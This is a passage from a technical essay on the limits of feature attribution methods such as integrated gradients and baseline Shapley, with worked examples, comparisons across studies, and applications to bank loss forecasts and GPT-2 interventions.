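Every complete method gives the feature an attribution of 2 in all three models, because it is the only feature the change can be attributed to. But raising the feature from 2 to 3 raises the output of the first model, has no effect on the second, and lowers the output of the third.

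Models with more than one feature can also have the same attributions but different slopes at the input. For x₁x₂ + x₁² at (2, 3) with a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients and baseline Shapley both attribute 7 to x₁ and 3 to x₂. Adding the term −5x₁(x₁ − 2), which is zero at both the baseline and the input, doesn't change these attributions. The term doesn't depend on x₂, so its attribution to x₂ is zero by dummy, and its attribution to x₁ is then zero by completeness. By linearity, the totals are still 7 and 3, but the slope in x₁ at the input drops from 7 to −3.

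### The theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues treat a user's question as a choice between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near the input. For example, raising a feature might raise the output or lower it. Suppose a user who sees an attribution of 2 answers "raise" with probability p. The answer is right for the first model in the table with probability p and for the third with probability 1 − p. The two probabilities add up to 1 for any p, so a user who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin does just as well.

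The theorem extends this to any number of features. If the attribution method is complete and linear, the user's lowest chance of being right over all models that fit the first hypothesis, plus the lowest chance over all models that fit the second, is at most 1. The theorem covers integrated gradients, baseline Shapley and SHAP. Linearity matters here only for additively separable models, where it combines with completeness to give each feature the change in its own term.

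The argument needs two conditions. First, the class of possible models must include models that behave differently near the input but have the same attribution, as the three models above do. Neural networks easily meet this condition. Second, the baseline must lie outside the region the question is about. With a baseline of 1.9 instead of 0, the three models have attributions of 0.1, 0 and −0.1, which correctly show the direction of the effect near 2.

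Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to three tasks:

- *Describing local behaviour*, such as whether the output rises or falls with a feature.
- *Recourse*, which means advising people how to change a decision about them.
- *Finding spurious features*, which the model uses but shouldn't, such as the background of a photograph.

A feature can receive zero attribution even when the model depends on it. The dummy axiom guarantees only that a feature the model ignores receives zero. For example, the model x − 2 ReLU(x − 1) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2, so x receives zero although it is the only feature that affects the output.

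The theorem concerns what a user can infer from the attributions. It doesn't rule out any combination of axioms, but two later papers say it does. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) says it proves that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although integrated gradients and baseline Shapley satisfy both. Sarpong and Commey say it proves that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable properties.

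### How far the result reaches

The theorem concerns the worst case, and trained networks may be better behaved than functions constructed as counterexamples. But even a simple function can cause the problem. The third model in the table contains a single ReLU, and its attribution is 2 although its slope at the input is −1. Bilodeau and colleagues also point out that many interpretability methods have already failed in practice.

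Users sometimes know more about the model than the theorem assumes. In a linear model, the attribution divided by the feature's change is exactly the slope. More generally, suppose the slope in feature i changes by at most L per unit of distance along the straight line, and the line has length D. Integrated gradients divided by the feature's change is the average slope along the line, so it differs from the slope at the input by at most LD/2. In the one-feature example, the average slope is 1 and D is 2, so the slope at the input lies between 1 − L and 1 + L. The attribution therefore guarantees a positive slope only if L is below 1. If the line crosses a kink where the slope jumps, no such L exists.

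*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) makes this dependence on prior knowledge precise. It defines an explanation as informative if the explanation reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the model might be. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, and the gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function. The gradient gives the slope at the input, but if the function can bend freely, the slope doesn't determine the output even a short distance away. This matters because the gradient seems the obvious replacement for an attribution. The paper also derives conditions under which explanations become informative.

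Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on the relevant inputs. To find out whether raising x from 2 to 3 helps, a user can run the model at 3. For a question about a whole neighbourhood, the user has to run the model at many points around the input. This takes more work, but the user gets an answer to the question, which an attribution may not provide.

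### The model and the data

Attributions can also mislead people who use them to learn about the data. Suppose two features are always equal in the training data. The models F = x₁ and F = x₂ then fit equally well, and training may produce either. The dummy and completeness axioms require all the credit to go to whichever feature the model uses.

Caraker and colleagues turned this observation into an impossibility theorem, which they checked by computer. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can match each model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature above or below every other. In their survey of 77 public data sets, 68 per cent had rankings that changed with retraining. Averaging the attributions of at least 25 models reduced such reversals to below 1 per cent, but equally useful features then tie. Such an average describes what models trained on these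 data have in common, so a lender explaining why it refused a loan still needs the attribution for the model that made the decision.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* raises the related objection that Shapley values and integrated gradients assign importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical relationship with the quantity being predicted. For example, let x₁ be a signal plus noise and x₂ the noise alone. The model x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal exactly. With a baseline of zeros and the input (5, 2), x₂ receives an attribution of −2, although x₂ alone gives no information about the signal. This attribution correctly describes the model, which does subtract x₂, and is wrong only if the user takes it to mean that x₂ is related to the signal.

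### Comparing the two methods on trained models

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues that the existing axioms tend to produce similar attributions. If so, choosing between integrated gradients and baseline Shapley should rarely matter much. Two earlier comparisons, both on small problems, reached different conclusions about this.

In *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms*, Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020) compared baseline Shapley with GIG, the version of integrated gradients they had helped develop for models with jumps. They drew 600 points with two strongly correlated features from clusters around (0, 0) and (1, 1), and trained an ensemble of decision trees to separate two classes. They then explained 20 points on the line x₁ = x₂, using the 600 points as baselines and averaging the results. Both methods gave the two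 features nearly equal credit.

The model was then retrained with extra points scattered evenly over a wider region. With 100 extra points, baseline Shapley gave the first feature more than twice as much credit as the second for some inputs. With 200, it gave the first feature up to six times as much. GIG's attributions stayed relatively stable.

Ward and colleagues conclude that the straight path is usually more robust, because hybrid inputs often lie in regions where the model has seen few examples. But the extra points also made the model more accurate in those regions. The researchers had deliberately chosen a problem with asymmetric true probabilities there, so the shift in baseline Shapley partly reflects something the model had learned about changing one feature without the other. Whether that belongs in the explanation depends on whether such changes can happen.

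*Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, by researchers at Wells Fargo, found smaller differences. They simulated 10,000 examples from each of two formulas, trained ReLU networks on them and explained 100 inputs using a baseline of 0.5 for every feature. The first formula was additively separable, so the two methods agree exactly on it, and they differed only slightly on the network. The methods differed more on the second formula, which included interactions such as 0.5x₃x₄² and 2 max(x₅, x₆), but not much more on its network than on the formula. The researchers judged the differences "not excessively big" and recommended baseline Shapley because it also works for decision trees.

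This judgement is too reassuring for individual inputs. In the second formula, x₅ and x₆ appear only in x₅ + x₆ + 2 max(x₅, x₆). If x₅ is 2 and x₆ is 1.9, integrated gradients attributes 4.5 to x₅ and 1.4 to x₆, which makes x₅ look about three times as important. Baseline Shapley attributes 3.1 to x₅ and 2.8 to x₆, so they look almost equally important.

The two studies also used different kinds of data. The Wells Fargo researchers drew the features independently, so hybrid inputs were as realistic as any others. The features in Ward and colleagues' study were strongly correlated, so many hybrids were unlike the original data. The choice of method probably matters more when features are correlated, as they often are in real tables. Neither study tested a large modern network.

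### Explaining a change in a bank's forecast

Some users do want to divide a known change. Large American banks forecast their losses for the Federal Reserve's stress tests, which assess whether they could keep lending through a severe recession. They also forecast losses on existing loans for their accounts. Between one year's forecast and the next, the loans, the economic scenario, the models, the business assumptions and the managers' adjustments may all have changed. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (Mei and Lin, 2026) considers how to explain why two such forecasts differ. Mei and Lin work at JPMorgan Chase but wrote in a personal capacity.

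Analysts often replace one input at a time and record how the forecast changes, so each input's share depends on the order of replacement. Baseline Shapley, with the first forecast's inputs as the baseline, avoids this dependence. With five groups of inputs, it requires 30 model runs beyond the two original forecasts.

If each group contains three inputs, treating all 15 separately takes 32,766 extra runs. Mei and Lin describe an alternative, the Owen value, which averages only over orders that keep each group together. It needs at most 510 extra runs here, but it is a different rule and generally gives different shares. Mei and Lin advise analysts to fix the groups before seeing any results.

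Integrated gradients is a poor fit for many of these inputs. There is no meaningful halfway point between two versions of a model's code, or between two portfolios that contain different loans. Forecasting systems also sort continuous quantities into bands, so the derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Mei and Lin therefore suggest using Shapley or Owen values for such inputs, possibly combined with gradients for the continuous ones. Hybrid runs can also fail, for example when a new model needs data that the old loan file lacks. In that case they recommend switching the model and the file together.

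A companion paper, *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026), divides the gap between forecast and actual losses among the models for defaults, loss severity and early repayment. Ignoring early repayment, suppose a bank has $1,000 million in loans. Its models predict that 4 per cent will default and that the bank will lose half of the defaulted amount, but 2 per cent default and the bank loses 40 per cent. The forecast loss is $20 million and the actual loss is $8 million, a gap of $12 million. Both baseline Shapley and integrated gradients attribute $9 million to the default model and $3 million to the severity model, because the loss is a simple product. Over several years the methods can disagree, because loans that default in one year can't default in the next, so the default model enters the formula more than once.

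### Accounting for a change and predicting one

The default model's share of the error is $9 million, but correcting only the default rate would reduce the forecast by $10 million, from $20 million to $10 million. Correcting only the severity would reduce it by $4 million. These reductions add up to $14 million, more than the whole gap, because each correction lowers the forecast by less once the other has been made.

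No division of the $12 million could match both effects. Attributions must sum to the total change, but the effects of separate interventions usually don't when features interact. Giving interacting features a joint attribution can reduce the problem. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) does this, after showing that ordinary attributions can fail even for simple functions with a single group of correlated features. In the bank's case, a joint attribution of $12 million to the two models matches the effect of correcting both, but not the effect of correcting only one.

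The axioms therefore support attributions as a way of dividing a change that has already happened, or that the user has specified by choosing a baseline. Other questions call for other calculations:

| Question | Calculation |
|---|---|
| How much did each feature contribute to the change from baseline to input? | Integrated gradients or baseline Shapley |
| What would a very small increase in this feature do to the output? | The gradient at the input |
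| What would the output be if this feature had another value? | A run of the model with that value |
| Does the model use this feature at all? | Runs with different values of the feature, at many inputs |
| Would changing this feature in the world change the outcome? | An experiment, or a causal model of the world |

The last question goes beyond the model. A lender's model may give higher scores to people with more savings, but moving borrowed money into a savings account won't make an applicant more likely to repay. Sarpong and Commey note that attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that researchers rarely state these assumptions.

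Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested how well attributions predict the effects of interventions inside the language model GPT-2 Small. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a layer's activations into a much longer list of features, most of them inactive at any one time. They trained small classifiers on these features to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and calculated attributions for them. Then they increased one feature at a time inside the language model and measured how its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

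For a classifier with a hidden layer, the size of a feature's attribution had a rank correlation of only 0.28 with the size of its effect, for both SHAP and integrated gradients. Neither method significantly predicted the effect's direction. The attribution methods correlated much more strongly with one another, at 0.42 to 0.80, so agreement between methods is not evidence that they predict interventions.

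The results for a linear classifier help explain the failure. In that classifier, SHAP and integrated gradients both equal the feature's weight times its distance from the average. These attributions didn't predict the direction of the effects, but the weights alone did, with a correlation of 0.41. The effect of increasing a feature depends on the slope, which here is the weight. The attribution's sign also depends on whether the feature is above or below average, and over many reviews these differences probably cancel out.

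The test is not entirely fair to the attribution methods, because the attributions describe the classifiers, while the interventions change the language model, which may use the same features differently. A user who wants to steer the language model has the same problem, but can avoid it by measuring the effects of the interventions directly, as Xie and Al-Moubayed did.
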